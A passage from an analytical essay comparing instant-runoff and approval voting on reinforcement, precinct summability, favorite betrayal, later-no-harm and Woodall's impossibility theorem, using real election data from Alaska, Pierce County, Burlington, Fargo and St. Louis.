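| B first, A second | 3 | 7 | 10 |
| C first, B second | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| C first, A second | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Drops out | B | C | C |
| Final round | A 8, C 6 | A 8, B 7 | B 16, A 13 |

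A wins the north and the south separately but loses the combined election because of six northern voters who ranked C first and B second. In the north, C reaches the final round, so these voters' second choices are never counted. In the combined election, C is eliminated and all six votes go to B.

No adjustment to the rounds can fix this without giving something else up. In the 1970s H. Peyton Young proved that scoring rules are the only ranked methods that satisfy reinforcement and a few mild conditions. A scoring rule, such as plurality or the Borda count, gives a fixed number of points for each position on a ballot and elects the candidate with the most points.

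*Axiomatic Characterization of Committee Scoring Rules* (2016) lists the other conditions as symmetry and continuity. Symmetry means that the method treats all voters alike and all candidates alike. Continuity means, roughly, that a small group of voters cannot keep overturning another group's result as that other group grows without limit. Intuitively, if results always combine consistently, each ballot must make a fixed contribution to a sum, and by symmetry that contribution can depend only on a candidate's position in the ranking.

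Young's theorem implies that many methods besides IRV fail reinforcement, including those that always elect a candidate who would beat every rival head-to-head. A critic who rejects IRV for failing reinforcement has to reject those methods too.

A similar result applies to approval ballots, which don't rank candidates. *Characterizations of Sequential Valuation Rules* (2023) shows that when every voter approves the same number of candidates, only three rules satisfy both reinforcement and symmetry: approval voting, the rule that elects the candidate with the fewest approvals, and the rule that declares everybody tied. When voters approve different numbers of candidates, other rules also satisfy both, such as the rule that divides each voter's one vote equally among the candidates they approve.

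### How often real elections can be split

McCune and Wilson (2025), in *Instant Runoff Voting and the Reinforcement Paradox*, asked in how many real IRV elections the voters could be divided into two groups that would each elect the same losing candidate. They used 416 elections: 331 American political contests, 58 Scottish ones and 27 from the American Psychological Association. When a race had more than three candidates, they ran the count until three remained. They then tested whether each race met the exact conditions for such a split to exist.

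| Split allowed | Elections tested | Elections that can be split |
|---|---|---|
| Any, races with three candidates | 132 | 19 (14.4%) |
| Any, all races reduced to three | 416 | 103 (24.8%) |
| Along precinct lines | 304 | 9 (3.0%) |
| Along district lines | 84 | 1 (1.2%) |

No split exists if one candidate has a majority of first choices, because that candidate must have a majority in at least one of the groups. This partly explains why the rate is higher for the reduced races. About two thirds of them had no majority winner among the last three candidates, compared with just under half of the original three-candidate races.

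The first two rates are high because the groups can be chosen ballot by ballot, after the votes are in. Such a split can mean little, as the 2023 race in Ward 7 of Minneapolis shows. Cashman led on first choices, won under IRV and would have beaten either rival head-to-head, while Foxworth finished third with 3.6 percent. Yet the ballots can be divided into two groups so that Graham, the runner-up, wins both.

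One such split puts 221 voters who ranked Cashman first and Graham second in a group with 222 Graham voters and the 222 Foxworth voters who did not rank Graham second. Cashman is eliminated by one vote, and Graham beats Foxworth by 443 to 222. Everyone else is in the second group, where Foxworth is eliminated and the other 68 Foxworth ballots all move to Graham, who beats Cashman by 3,656 to 3,648. The 665 voters in the first group are chosen to produce this result and need not have anything else in common.

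Precinct lines exist before anyone votes, so the 3.0 percent figure is a better measure of how often a loser could plausibly claim to have won both parts of a city. Even that figure is on the high side, because it counts any combination of precincts. A district with 16 precincts can be split in two in 32,767 ways, and many of those splits would look arbitrary on a map. On the other hand, the ballot files do not record education, race or age, so nobody can test whether a candidate won both halves of an electorate divided by one of those traits.

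In earlier simulations, Plassmann and Tideman drew two groups of voters at random, merged them, and found the paradox in only about 0.02 percent of cases. Their figure estimates how often merging two given groups produces the paradox, whereas McCune and Wilson's estimates how often someone looking for a split that produces it can find one.

Oakland's District 4 is one of the few races with a simple geographic split. Resnick won the two northernmost of its 16 precincts and the other 14 counted together, but lost the district. Hutchinson must have finished last in the first round in one of those two areas. Otherwise Resnick would have beaten Hutchinson head-to-head in both, and therefore in the whole district. Hutchinson led Manigo by only 37 first-round votes, according to a post on the Election Law Blog, so their order could easily differ between the two areas.

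Resnick's grievance is understandable but not very strong, because more voters in the district preferred Hutchinson. Begich had a stronger grievance in Alaska. He would have won two separate elections, one among overseas voters and 12 of the 40 state House districts and the other among the remaining 28 districts. He would also have beaten each rival one-on-one statewide. But McCune and Wilson could not find a clean regional split there.

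### Adding results by precinct

Under approval voting, each precinct can publish one total per candidate, and anyone can add the totals to find the winner. In *Precinct Summability*, testimony to Vermont legislators, Bristow Johnson (2023) argued that election methods should have this property because it keeps the count decentralized and open to checking.

In practice, IRV elections can't always be decided by adding up precinct totals. First-choice totals settle the race only when a candidate has a majority, as happened in 68 of McCune and Wilson's 132 three-candidate races. Otherwise officials need to know the lower rankings on each ballot. Precincts could publish a total for every possible ranking, but that requires nine totals with three candidates, 205 with five, and more than six million with ten.

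Reinforcement is related to precinct addition, but a method can fail the first and still allow the second. Methods based on head-to-head contests fail reinforcement, yet many of them need only the head-to-head totals from each precinct, which are 90 numbers when there are ten candidates. IRV is harder to add up by precinct because nobody knows which lower rankings will matter until the order of elimination is settled.

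Most American states collect summary totals from cities or counties. The Ranked Choice Voting Resource Center's *Speeding Up RCV Results Production* (2024) explains that these totals are not enough for IRV, which requires the cast vote records. Alaska sends its ballot data to one location. According to the center, software runs all the rounds in seconds or minutes once the data arrive, so the delay comes from gathering the records.

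Election officials handle this with two kinds of technology. The Virginia Department of Elections' *RCTab Security Approval* describes voting machines that scan the ballots and export a cast vote record, and separate software that counts it. One such program is the open-source RCTab, which the center developed with the software team Bright Spots. Officials can also publish first-choice totals on election night and run provisional rounds as more records come in. But a late batch of ballots may alter who is eliminated, so the provisional winner can change abruptly.

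Precinct totals make approval voting easier to audit. Officials can hand-count one precinct and compare the result with its published total. An error of ten votes in a candidate's precinct total changes that candidate's overall total by ten. STAR Voting, a group that promotes a rival method based on scoring candidates, makes a similar case for local checks. Under IRV, auditors can compare paper ballots with their electronic records, but they have to rerun the whole count to learn whether an error affects the outcome.

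Publishing the cast vote record addresses part of the complaint about central counting, because outsiders can run the rounds themselves. Outside groups, including FairVote, alerted Alameda County's registrar to a software setting that had produced the wrong winner in Oakland's District 4. Checking an IRV result this way is still harder than checking an approval result, which only requires addition, because it takes software and access to every ballot record.

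Recounts differ for the same reason. In an approval election, the gap between the top two totals shows how many votes would have to change. In an IRV election, the closest margin may come in an earlier round. In San Francisco's 2020 District 7 race, Melgar won the final round by 2,191 votes but had avoided elimination in the previous round by only 797. A recount threshold based only on the final margin would have missed the closer contest.

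## Favorite betrayal and when ranking a favorite first backfires

The Alaskans who ranked Palin first, Begich second and Peltola last would have gotten a better result if enough of them had stayed home. They could also have gotten that result by ranking Begich first, which would have taken fewer voters. Theorists call it favorite betrayal when voters get a better result by ranking another candidate above their favorite. Plurality voters know it as voting for the lesser of two evils. Clelland notes that voters often hear that IRV lets them rank their favorite first without risk.

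### The criterion and its stronger version

A method passes the favorite betrayal criterion if no voter has to place another candidate above a favorite to get the best available result. Small (2010), in *Geometric construction of voting methods that protect voters' first choices*, points out that betraying a favorite may still achieve that result under a method that passes. The criterion only requires that some ballot with the favorite at the top do at least as well.

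Small also defines a stronger version, under which no voter ever has to rank another candidate above or equal to their favorite. Antiplurality voting, which gives a candidate one point for every ballot that does not rank them last, passes it. Voters may gain by falsely ranking a dangerous rival last, but they never gain by moving their favorite out of first place. This protection has little practical value, because first and second place earn the same point. Small found that most methods that pass the stronger version have this weakness.

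### Why approval voters never need to drop their favorite

Approval voting passes the ordinary version of the favorite betrayal criterion. If a voter adds their favorite to a ballot that left it out, only the favorite's total changes, rising by one. Either the result stays the same or the favorite wins or joins a tie for first, so the voter never does worse. This holds for any number of candidates, however others vote.

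It fails the stronger version. *Is Approval Voting Strategyproof?*, an explainer by a supporter of the method, shows why with a voter who prefers A to B and B to C. The voter faces one of two situations:

| Votes for A from others | Votes for B from others | Votes for C from others | Best sincere ballot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 10 | A only |
| 10 | 100 | 100 | A and B |

In the second situation, the voter can keep C from winning only by approving B, which gives B at least as much support as A on that ballot. *Is Approval Voting Strategyproof?* concludes that approving the favorite is always safe, so the voter's difficulty is deciding how far down their ranking to approve.

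That safety depends on the election ending after one count. St. Louis uses approval voting in a primary that sends two candidates to a second election. Suppose C leads the primary, A and B are tied for second place, and C would beat A in the second election but lose to B. A voter who prefers A to B and B to C does better to approve B but not A, because approving both keeps them tied, and A might advance and lose to C. Merrill and Nagel (1987), in *The effect of approval balloting on strategic voting under alternative decision rules*, found more generally that adding stages to approval voting can encourage insincere ballots.

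### What Brams and Fishburn proved about sincere voting

Brams and Fishburn proved that an approval ballot is admissible exactly when it marks all of the voter's favorites and none of the voter's least-liked candidates. A voter who strictly ranks four candidates in the order A, B, C, D therefore has four admissible ballots, all of which include A: A alone; A and B; A and C; and A, B and C. Under plurality, the same voter has three admissible votes, for A, B or C, and two of them are not for the favorite.

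Brams and Fishburn call a method sincere for a voter if all of that voter's admissible ballots are sincere. They call it strategyproof for the voter if there is only one admissible ballot, which leaves nothing to calculate. Their results depend on how many levels of preference the voter has:

| Levels of preference | Methods that are always sincere | Methods that are always strategyproof |
|---|---|---|
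| Two | All | Approval voting only |
| Three | Approval voting only | None |
| Four or more | None | None |

The table covers only single-ballot methods in which voters do not rank candidates, such as plurality or a rule that everyone must mark exactly two names, so it does not show that approval voting resists strategy better than IRV.

The problem in the last row is real but unusual. Suppose every other voter approves either A and B or C and D, so that the candidates in each pair have equal totals. A voter who prefers A to B to C to D does not know which pair is ahead. Approving A and C breaks the tie in the voter's favor whichever pair is ahead. Approving B as well would leave A and B tied if their pair were ahead. The voter therefore does best by approving C but not B, despite preferring B to C.

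This ballot is insincere, but it still includes the favorite. It also depends on exact ties between candidates, which hardly ever occur in public elections. According to *Is Approval Voting Strategyproof?*, Jean-François Laslier proved in 2009 that the best approval ballot is always sincere in a fairly realistic model of a large electorate.

### How 2,582 Palin voters could have elected Begich

In Alaska's August 2022 election, Begich trailed Palin by 5,163 first choices. Each Palin voter who moved Begich from second place to first would have closed the gap by two. If 2,582 (7.6 percent) of the 34,049 people who ranked Palin first, Begich second and Peltola third had done so, Begich would have led Palin by 56,392 to 56,391. Palin would have been eliminated, and Begich would have beaten Peltola in the final round, giving these voters their second choice instead of their last.

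There was no risk of too many people switching, because all 34,049 already preferred Begich to Peltola. Their ballots would have counted for him in that final round whether they ranked him first or second. But staying home would have stopped helping him if too many of them had done it.

*Is Approval Voting Strategyproof?* argues that these voters could have approved both Republicans. Approval voting removes the need for betrayal, so they would not have had to place Begich above Palin, but it does not guarantee that the compromise candidate wins. Changing the result this way would have taken many more of them. If everyone else had approved only a first choice, Begich would have needed approvals from 21,990 of these voters, or 65 percent, to pass Peltola's 75,799. Approvals from Peltola's supporters would have lowered that number.

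### Pierce County, where too much compromise would have failed

Pierce County, Washington, used IRV to elect its county executive in 2008. Among the last three candidates, Goings had the fewest votes and was eliminated, and McCarthy then beat Bunney by 136,346 to 132,292. Graham-Squire and McCune found that some of Bunney's supporters could have elected Goings, whom they preferred to McCarthy, by ranking Goings first.

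| Bunney voters who put Goings first | Bunney | McCarthy | Goings | Drops out | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 118,690 | 92,208 | 77,417 | Goings | McCarthy |
| 15,000 | 103,690 | 92,208 | 92,417 | McCarthy | Goings |
| 27,000 | 91,690 | 92,208 | 104,417 | Bunney | McCarthy |

The plan works only if between 14,792 and 26,481 people switch. If fewer switch, Goings still finishes last, and if more do, Bunney finishes last and McCarthy beats Goings by about 119,600 to 105,100. The plan would therefore have failed if all 27,661 people who ranked Bunney first and Goings second had joined in.

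Begich could beat Peltola head-to-head and only needed to reach the final round. Goings would have lost to McCarthy head-to-head, so he could win only by facing Bunney in the final round. Enough of Bunney's supporters would have had to abandon their favorite to eliminate McCarthy, but not so many that they eliminated Bunney.

### When a favorite is safe to rank first

IRV solves the most familiar version of the problem. *Strategic Voting and Nomination* (Green-Armytage, 2013) gives an example with three candidates, here called Right, Center and Left. Right has 49 percent of first choices, Center 48 percent and Left 3 percent. Under plurality, Right wins unless Left's supporters vote for Center. Under IRV, they can rank Left first and Center second. Left drops out, their ballots transfer to Center, and Center wins 51 to 49.

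The danger comes when Left grows. Half of Center's supporters in the example have Left as their second choice. Suppose they switch to Left, while Center's other supporters still prefer Right to Left:

| First choices for Right, Center, Left | Second choice of Center's voters | Final round | Safe to rank Left first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49%, 48%, 3% | Split evenly | Center 51, Right 49 | Yes |
| 49%, 24%, 27% | Right | Right 73, Left 27 | No |
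| 49%, 24%, 27% | Left | Left 51, Right 49 | Yes |

In the second row, Left's supporters have eliminated Center and elected Right, their last choice. If 2 percent of the electorate had ranked Center first instead of Left, Center would have won.

Ranking a favorite first is safe if the favorite is too weak to eliminate the compromise candidate or strong enough to win the final round. It backfires when the favorite is between those two levels, as Palin was. As a small party gains support over several elections, ranking its candidate first may therefore go from safe at 3 percent to harmful for its supporters at 27 percent.

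Green-Armytage also proved that an IRV election is safe from strategy when one candidate would beat every rival head-to-head and has more than a third of first choices. Before the final round, at least three candidates remain, so the one in last place has at most a third of the votes. The candidate with more than a third therefore reaches the final round and wins it head-to-head. That candidate's supporters have no reason to help a rival, so no group can get a result it likes better by changing its ballots.

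McCarthy narrowly missed this protection. She would have beaten either rival head-to-head, but she had only 32 percent of the votes among the last three candidates. About 3,900 more first choices would have put her above a third.

### How often betrayal would have worked

Graham-Squire and McCune examined 182 American races without a first-round majority. In seven of them (3.8 percent), some group of voters could have elected a candidate it preferred to the winner by ranking that candidate first. Favorite betrayal was thus more common in their database than monotonicity failures or no-show paradoxes. Besides the Alaska and Pierce County races, the seven were Burlington's 2009 mayoral election, Oakland's 2010 mayoral election, two Minneapolis city council races and one in Berkeley.

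Their definition counts an election if any set of switches works, even when a larger set would fail. Green-Armytage uses a stricter test, which requires the switch to work when everyone who prefers the compromise candidate to the winner ranks the compromise candidate first. Only Alaska, Burlington and the 2021 race in Ward 2 of Minneapolis pass that test, and they make up 1.6 percent of the database. In all three, the winner would have lost to some rival head-to-head.

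The stricter figure is the better guide to how often voters face an incentive they can act on, because it leaves out cases like Pierce County that require careful coordination. The Burlington case was as simple as Alaska's. Montroll trailed Wright by 743 first choices, so 372 of the 1,513 people who ranked Wright first and Montroll second could have kept Montroll from being eliminated by swapping the two. Montroll would then have beaten Kiss, the actual winner.

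### Whether voters act on the incentive

Graham-Squire and McCune argue that voters would seldom know when to compromise. In Pierce County, Bunney's supporters would have had to predict that Bunney would lose to McCarthy, that Goings would finish close behind McCarthy, and how many others would switch. This argument is a convincing defense of IRV in Pierce County and in the similar Oakland and Berkeley cases.

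Graham-Squire and McCune regard Alaska as the one election in which voters might have foreseen that ranking their favorite first would backfire. Palin was nationally known and polarizing, while Peltola was a moderate. Palin's supporters could have guessed that she would lose to Peltola and that Begich was the Republicans' better chance, but few seem to have acted on this.

The same candidates ran again in November 2022, along with Chris Bye, who received less than 2 percent of the vote. By then voters had seen the full August results, which were better information than any poll. Palin still finished about 5,000 votes ahead of Begich. Peltola gained support, would have beaten each rival head-to-head, and defeated Palin by a wider margin than in August. Graham-Squire and McCune found none of August's failures in the November ballots and concluded that voters do not seem to respond strategically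 even when they have excellent information.

The rerun is good evidence that Palin's supporters did not move to Begich in large numbers. It is weaker evidence that voters won't rank another candidate above their favorite when doing so would help them, because Begich would have lost to Peltola in November anyway. Some Palin supporters may have noticed that Peltola was gaining and seen no point in switching. The rerun is also a single case, with the same candidates and only three months between the elections.

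IRV's failure affects voters even if they never act on the incentive. The Palin supporters who voted honestly in August got their last choice, although their second choice could have won if enough of them had ranked him first. Their honesty did make the ballots a more accurate record of opinion.

Small adds that voters do not have to work out the strategy themselves, because campaigns and activists can do it and advise their supporters. However, *How Many Votes Is a Lie Worth?* (Berker, Conitzer and colleagues, 2026) cites research on Australian parties that lost support after telling their voters to rank candidates tactically.

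### How IRV and approval voting compare on strategy in general

Favorite betrayal is only one kind of strategic voting. Green-Armytage measured how often, under each of eight methods, some group of voters could change their ballots and get a result they all preferred while everyone else voted sincerely. One set of tests used more than 6,000 imaginary elections, which Green-Armytage built from the 0-to-100 ratings people gave politicians in the American National Election Studies between 1968 and 2008.

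The table shows how often any strategy could work and how often a group could succeed just by giving one candidate more support, which Green-Armytage calls compromising.

| Method | Any strategy, 3 candidates | Any strategy, 6 candidates | Compromising, 3 candidates | Compromising, 6 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRV | 3% | 22% | 2% | 14% |
| Plurality | 29% | 70% | 29% | 70% |
| Approval voting | 58% | 88% | 22% | 55% |

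IRV was also among the methods least vulnerable to strategy in Green-Armytage's other models, though its advantage shrinks when there are many candidates. In one spatial model with 30 candidates, a simple strategy could change the IRV result 72 percent of the time. The political economist Nicolaus Tideman compared seven methods using 87 elections and found IRV the least vulnerable and approval voting the most.

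The approval figures need to be read differently because Green-Armytage assumed that a sincere voter approves every candidate rated above that voter's average, and counted any other ballot as strategic. If a voter who likes A best and B second switches from approving only A to approving both, that counts as compromising in the table, even though both ballots include A and are sincere by Brams and Fishburn's definition. Approval voting's rate of forced favorite betrayal is zero in every column.

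The figures still matter because they show that approval voters often have a reason to consider how others will vote before deciding how far down their preferences to approve candidates. IRV voters have such a reason less often, but when they do, acting on it usually means ranking another candidate above their favorite. In the three-candidate survey elections, compromising alone accounts for about two thirds of the cases in which any strategy works under IRV.

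Later work helps explain why IRV resists manipulation so well. Durand (2025), in *Why Instant-Runoff Voting Is So Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation*, studied what he calls a Super Condorcet Winner, a candidate who has more than an equal share of first choices against any set of rivals: more than half against any one opponent, more than a third against any two, and so on. *Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?* (2026) notes that IRV always elects such a candidate and that no group can then change the result to its advantage. Green-Armytage's safe case is the three-candidate version of this condition.

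Durand used a model in which a share *θ* of voters have the same ranking and the rest rank at random. In any field of *k* candidates, the shared favorite receives on average *θ* + (1 − *θ*)/*k* of the first choices, which is more than 1/*k* whenever *θ* is above zero. In a large electorate, even slight agreement therefore almost certainly protects an IRV result. A two-round election with five candidates needs *θ* above about 9 percent for the same protection.

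Durand compares the model to simplified models of magnets in physics, which are unrealistic in detail but explain large-scale behavior. However, the model contains only one shared opinion, so it leaves out an important case for this question, electorates with rival camps and a compromise candidate between them, like those in Alaska and Burlington.

Berker and colleagues instead measure how powerful a false ballot can be. They ask how many extra copies of a voter's honest ballot would guarantee that voter a result at least as good as the one from their best false ballot. The worst-case number is the method's manipulation leverage. With *n* voters, it is *n* − 1 for IRV and about half of *n* for plurality. For the Borda count with *m* candidates, it is *m* − 2, however many people vote.

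Their worst case for IRV is a favorite betrayal. With 21 voters, it looks like this:

| Voters | 1 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st choice | A | B | C | D |
| 2nd choice | B | C | D | any |
| 3rd choice | C | D | B | any |
| 4th choice | D | A | A | any |

If everyone votes honestly, A is eliminated first, then C, and D beats B by 15 to 6, provided D's voters all keep D first. If the voter in the first column ranks C first instead, B is eliminated before C, and C beats D by 11 to 10. The voter then gets their third choice instead of their last. To be sure of a result at least as good with an honest ballot, the voter would need 20 more people with the same ranking, enough to give A an outright majority. Nineteen would not be enough if ties were broken in D's favor.

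The example relies on unlucky ties, and real cases can be much milder. In Alaska, 2,582 false ballots would have elected Begich, while 5,241 additional honest voters with the same ranking, about twice as many, would have elected Palin.

Manipulation leverage also doesn't measure how often strategy works. The Borda count has the best possible score among methods whose leverage does not grow with the electorate, yet Green-Armytage found it highly vulnerable to strategy. Under IRV, opportunities for strategy are rare but can be very powerful. Berker and colleagues do not calculate leverage for approval voting and leave approval ballots to future work. Extending the measure to those ballots will require deciding which of a voter's several sincere ballots counts as the honest one.

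## Later-no-harm and whether supporting a second choice can defeat the first

Approval voters can always approve their favorite safely, but approving any other candidate can elect that candidate instead, because every approval counts in full from the start. Under IRV, ranking someone second never hurts the candidate ranked first, although voters sometimes do better by moving their favorite out of first place.

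In *Monotonicity of single-seat preferential election rules*, the mathematician Douglas Woodall (1997) calls this protection later-no-harm and defines it as the condition that adding a later preference to a ballot never harms a candidate already listed on it. Later-no-help requires that the addition never help such a candidate. Harming a candidate means lowering the candidate's probability of winning, so the definitions also cover ties.

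### Why IRV passes both criteria

An IRV count uses a lower choice only after every candidate ranked above it has been eliminated, so that choice can neither hurt nor help those candidates. In Alaska's August 2022 election, the count never used the second choices of Peltola's supporters, so those choices could not have hurt her. It used the second choices of voters who ranked Begich first only after he had been eliminated.

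According to Woodall, IRV passes later-no-harm only if officials break ties for last place at random. If they look at lower rankings instead, a voter's support for a second choice could save that candidate and eliminate the voter's first choice.

### How a second approval can defeat a favorite

FairVote's *Single-winner Voting Method Comparison Chart* (2009) gives an example with 100 voters. Sixty think A is best and C is horrible, while forty think the reverse. Nobody knows much about B, but both camps prefer B to the candidate they dislike, so everyone approves B as insurance.

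| A's supporters who approve only A | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 100 | 40 | B |
| 40 | 60 | 60 | 40 | A and B tie |
| 41 | 60 | 59 | 40 | A |

A's supporters defeated their own favorite by also approving their second choice. A had a majority, so they did not need to approve anyone else, but they could not be sure of that when they voted.

Something similar could have happened in Alaska, where 47,407 people ranked Peltola first and Begich second. If 21,990 of them, fewer than half, had approved both candidates and everyone else had approved only a first choice, Begich would have finished ahead of Peltola, who would otherwise have won.

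Approval voting does pass later-no-help. An approval for B adds nothing to A's total, so it cannot help A win.

### Whether the criterion applies to approval ballots

Some comparison tables list later-no-harm as "not applicable" to approval voting. An approval ballot does not rank the approved candidates, so no mark is "later" than another, and a test that uses only the ballots cannot show that a mark for B harmed a candidate the voter liked better.

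Later-no-harm was defined for rankings, so it can reasonably be read as not applying to approval ballots. Woodall applies it anyway, treating an approval ballot as a ranking that stops early and counting every name on it equally, and approval voting then fails. It also fails if the test is based on voters' preferences, because a voter who prefers A to B can make A lose by also approving B.

The choice between the readings affects approval voting's entry in a table of criteria and whether Woodall's theorem about ranked methods applies to it. Under either reading, a voter runs the same risk that approving a second choice will defeat the first.

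### When IRV voters gain by ranking fewer candidates

Later-no-harm protects the candidates already on a ballot. It does not guarantee that the person filling it in gets a better result by ranking more of them. The following example adapts one from Woodall (1994), in *Properties of Preferential Election Rules*, by adding a fourth candidate, D:

| Voters | 10 | 7 | 6 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st choice | A | C | B | D |
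| 2nd choice | B | A | C | B |
| 3rd choice | none | none | A | C |
| 4th choice | none | none | none | A |

D drops out first, and D's two ballots move to B, putting B ahead of C by 8 to 7. C therefore drops out next, and A, the last choice of D's supporters, beats B by 17 to 8.

If those two voters had ranked only D, their ballots would have been exhausted after the first round. B would have dropped out with 6 votes to C's 7, and C, their third choice, would have beaten A, their fourth choice and the actual winner, by 13 to 10.

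D loses in both cases, so later-no-harm holds. The extra rankings hurt C by keeping B in the race, but the criterion does not cover harm to C because the shorter ballot did not rank C.

Under instant-runoff voting with three candidates, a voter cannot gain by leaving off a second choice. The second choice counts only after the first has been eliminated, when two candidates remain, and the ballot can then only help the one the voter prefers. This was true for every voter in Alaska's August election.

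### Why no ranked method can have everything

Woodall's 1997 theorem shows that IRV's protection has a price. No ranked method that meets some basic conditions can satisfy all four of these criteria:

- monotonicity;
- later-no-harm;
- later-no-help;
- mutual majority, which requires that if more than half the voters rank some set of candidates above everyone else, one of that set wins.

The basic conditions are mild. The method must treat all voters and all candidates equally, its result must depend only on the proportion of each kind of ballot, and the frequency of ties must approach zero as the number of voters grows. Voters must also be free to rank only some of the candidates.

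The proof assumes that a method satisfies all four criteria, then applies it to a series of related elections to derive a contradiction. The version below uses 300 voters and leaves out the tiny adjustments that Woodall makes to avoid ties. "90 AC" means that 90 voters rank A first, C second and nobody else.

| Step | Ballots | What must happen | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 105 AC, 90 B, 105 CA | A and C tie | Mutual majority and equal treatment |
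| 2 | 90 AC, 90 B, 120 CA | C wins | Monotonicity: 15 voters raised C |
| 3 | 90 AC, 90 B, 120 C | C wins | Later-no-help |
| 4 | 90 ACB, 90 B, 120 CBA | C wins, so B loses | Later-no-harm |
| 5 | 90 ABC, 90 BAC, 120 C | A or B wins; suppose A | Mutual majority |
| 6 | 90 A, 90 BAC, 120 C | A wins | Later-no-help |
| 7 | 90 ACB, 90 BAC, 120 C | A wins, so C loses | Later-no-harm |
| 8 | 90 ACB, 90 BAC, 120 CBA | A wins | Later-no-help, applied to steps 4 and 7 |
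| 9 | 100 ACB, 90 BAC, 110 CBA | A wins, so C loses | Monotonicity: 10 voters raised A |
| 10 | 100 ACB, 100 BAC, 100 CBA | C loses | Monotonicity: 10 voters lowered C |

At step 8, B cannot win because B lost at step 4 and B's supporters cannot help B by adding A and C below B. C cannot win because C lost at step 7 and C's supporters cannot help C by adding B and A below C. That leaves only A. At step 10, however, the three candidates are in identical positions, so all three must tie, which contradicts the conclusion that C loses.

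IRV passes every step except the last. At step 9, C has 110 first choices and loses to A in the final round. At step 10, ten of those first choices move to B, so all three candidates tie, and eliminating one at random gives C a one-in-three chance of winning. Losing votes has helped C, which is a monotonicity failure.

If approval voting counts every name listed as an approval, it departs from the argument at step 4, where 210 voters add B below the candidates they prefer. B then wins with 300 approvals to 210 for each rival.

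Woodall (1996), in *Monotonicity and Single-Seat Election Rules*, describes Descending Acquiescing Coalitions (DAC), a method he designed to give up only later-no-harm. For each set of candidates, DAC counts the voters who do not prefer anyone outside the set to anyone inside it. It then goes through the sets from the largest count to the smallest, eliminating the candidates outside each set and skipping any set that would eliminate everyone left.

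| Method | Monotonicity | Later-no-harm | Later-no-help | Mutual majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRV | Fails | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Approval voting, on Woodall's reading | Passes | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| Plurality | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| DAC | Passes | Fails | Passes | Passes |

Under the theorem, every ranked method must fail at least one of the four criteria. Approval voting fails two, so the theorem does not justify its later-no-harm failure. Approval voting fails later-no-harm because it counts every mark at once, which is also why it is monotonic. IRV satisfies later-no-harm by counting a voter's lower choices only after the higher ones have been eliminated, which makes the result depend on the order of elimination.

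Defenders of IRV can fairly cite the theorem to argue that IRV's monotonicity failures cannot be fixed without giving up another property. Woodall also proved that, among the properties he studied, only two maximal combinations include both later-no-harm and later-no-help, and that plurality has one and IRV the other. A combination is maximal if no other property from his list can be added to it.

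### Bullet voting and the Burr dilemma

FairVote argues that methods that fail later-no-harm encourage bullet voting, in which people support only their favorite. If enough people did this, approval voting would work like plurality voting and split votes in the same way.

Approval voting can give voters an incentive to approve only one candidate. *A superior voting system* (The Dartmouth, 2005), which defends the method, accepts that this is sometimes a voter's best choice, especially for someone with a clear favorite.

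Jack Nagel's *The Burr Dilemma in Approval Voting* (2007), which the range-voting advocates Smith and Smith quote at length, describes how the problem could grow between allies. Suppose 30 voters prefer A, 30 prefer B, and both groups want to keep out C, who has 40 supporters.

| A's supporters who bullet vote | B's supporters who bullet vote | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 60 | 60 | 40 | A and B tie |
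| 10 | 0 | 60 | 50 | 40 | A |
| 10 | 10 | 50 | 50 | 40 | A and B tie |
| 25 | 25 | 35 | 35 | 40 | C |

If all of A's and B's supporters approve both candidates, A and B only tie, so each campaign has a reason to ask some supporters to approve only its own candidate. If both campaigns keep doing this, C wins. Nagel compares this to the game of Chicken, in which each side wants the other to give way but both lose if neither does. If B's supporters are certain to approve only B, A's supporters do best to approve both A and B, because they prefer B to C.

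Nagel named the dilemma after Aaron Burr. In the first four US presidential elections, each elector cast two equal votes, which Nagel regards as a form of approval voting. In 1800 the electors who supported Thomas Jefferson and Burr voted for both, and the two tied. Nagel warns about allies losing to the other side, but Smith and Smith point out that this did not happen in 1800. The tie illustrates the first row of the table but not the last.

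IRV removes this particular standoff. If A and B have 30 first choices each and the third candidate has 40, either A or B drops out and the other wins with 60, as long as their supporters rank both. Smith and Smith accept that approval voting has the problem but say that Nagel overlooked favorite betrayal under IRV. They name three elections that would have gone wrong under IRV and one, Portugal's in 1986, that would have gone wrong under approval voting. They concede that these are too few examples to settle which problem is more common.

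### How many candidates voters approve

MPR News (2026) reports that Fargo, North Dakota, used approval voting in 2020, 2022 and 2024 and returned to traditional voting in 2026. The approval.vote page *St. Louis, MO Mayor* (2025) and the site's pages on other races give the numbers of ballots and approvals in the Fargo elections and the St. Louis primaries.

| Race | Candidates | Approvals per ballot | Ballots approving only one | Source |
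|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fargo commission 2020, two seats | 7 | 2.3 | Unknown | approval.vote |
| Fargo commission 2022, two seats | 15 | 3.1 | Unknown | Clelland |
| Fargo commission 2024, two seats | 7 | 2.2 | Unknown | approval.vote |
| Fargo mayor 2022 | 7 | 1.6 | At least 41% | approval.vote |
| St. Louis mayor 2021 | 4 | 1.6 | At least 43% | approval.vote |
| St. Louis mayor 2025 | 4 | 1.4 | 67% | approval.vote |
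| St. Louis comptroller 2025 | 3 | 1.2 | At least 77% | approval.vote |
| St. Louis Ward 3 2025 | 3 | 1.3 | At least 72% | approval.vote |
| St. Louis Ward 11 2025 | 3 | 1.1 | At least 86% | approval.vote |

The minimums follow from the averages. If everyone who approved more than one candidate approved exactly two, an average of 1.2 would mean that 80 percent approved only one. If some voters approved three or more, that share would be higher.

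The Fargo commission figures are weak evidence about bullet voting, because people filling two seats have a reason to mark two names under any method. The Center for Election Science, which campaigns for approval voting, gives an average of only 1.8 marks per ballot for 2020 in *Fargo's First Approval Voting Election*, and 1.37 for the 2022 mayoral race in *Fargo's Second Approval Voting Election Runs Smoothly*. These lower figures could come from dividing the same vote totals by more ballots, perhaps including ballots that left the race blank. The first article also gives an average of 1.6 for 2018, when Fargo filled two seats by plurality, so by the center's figures approval voting added only about 0.2 marks per ballot in the commission race.

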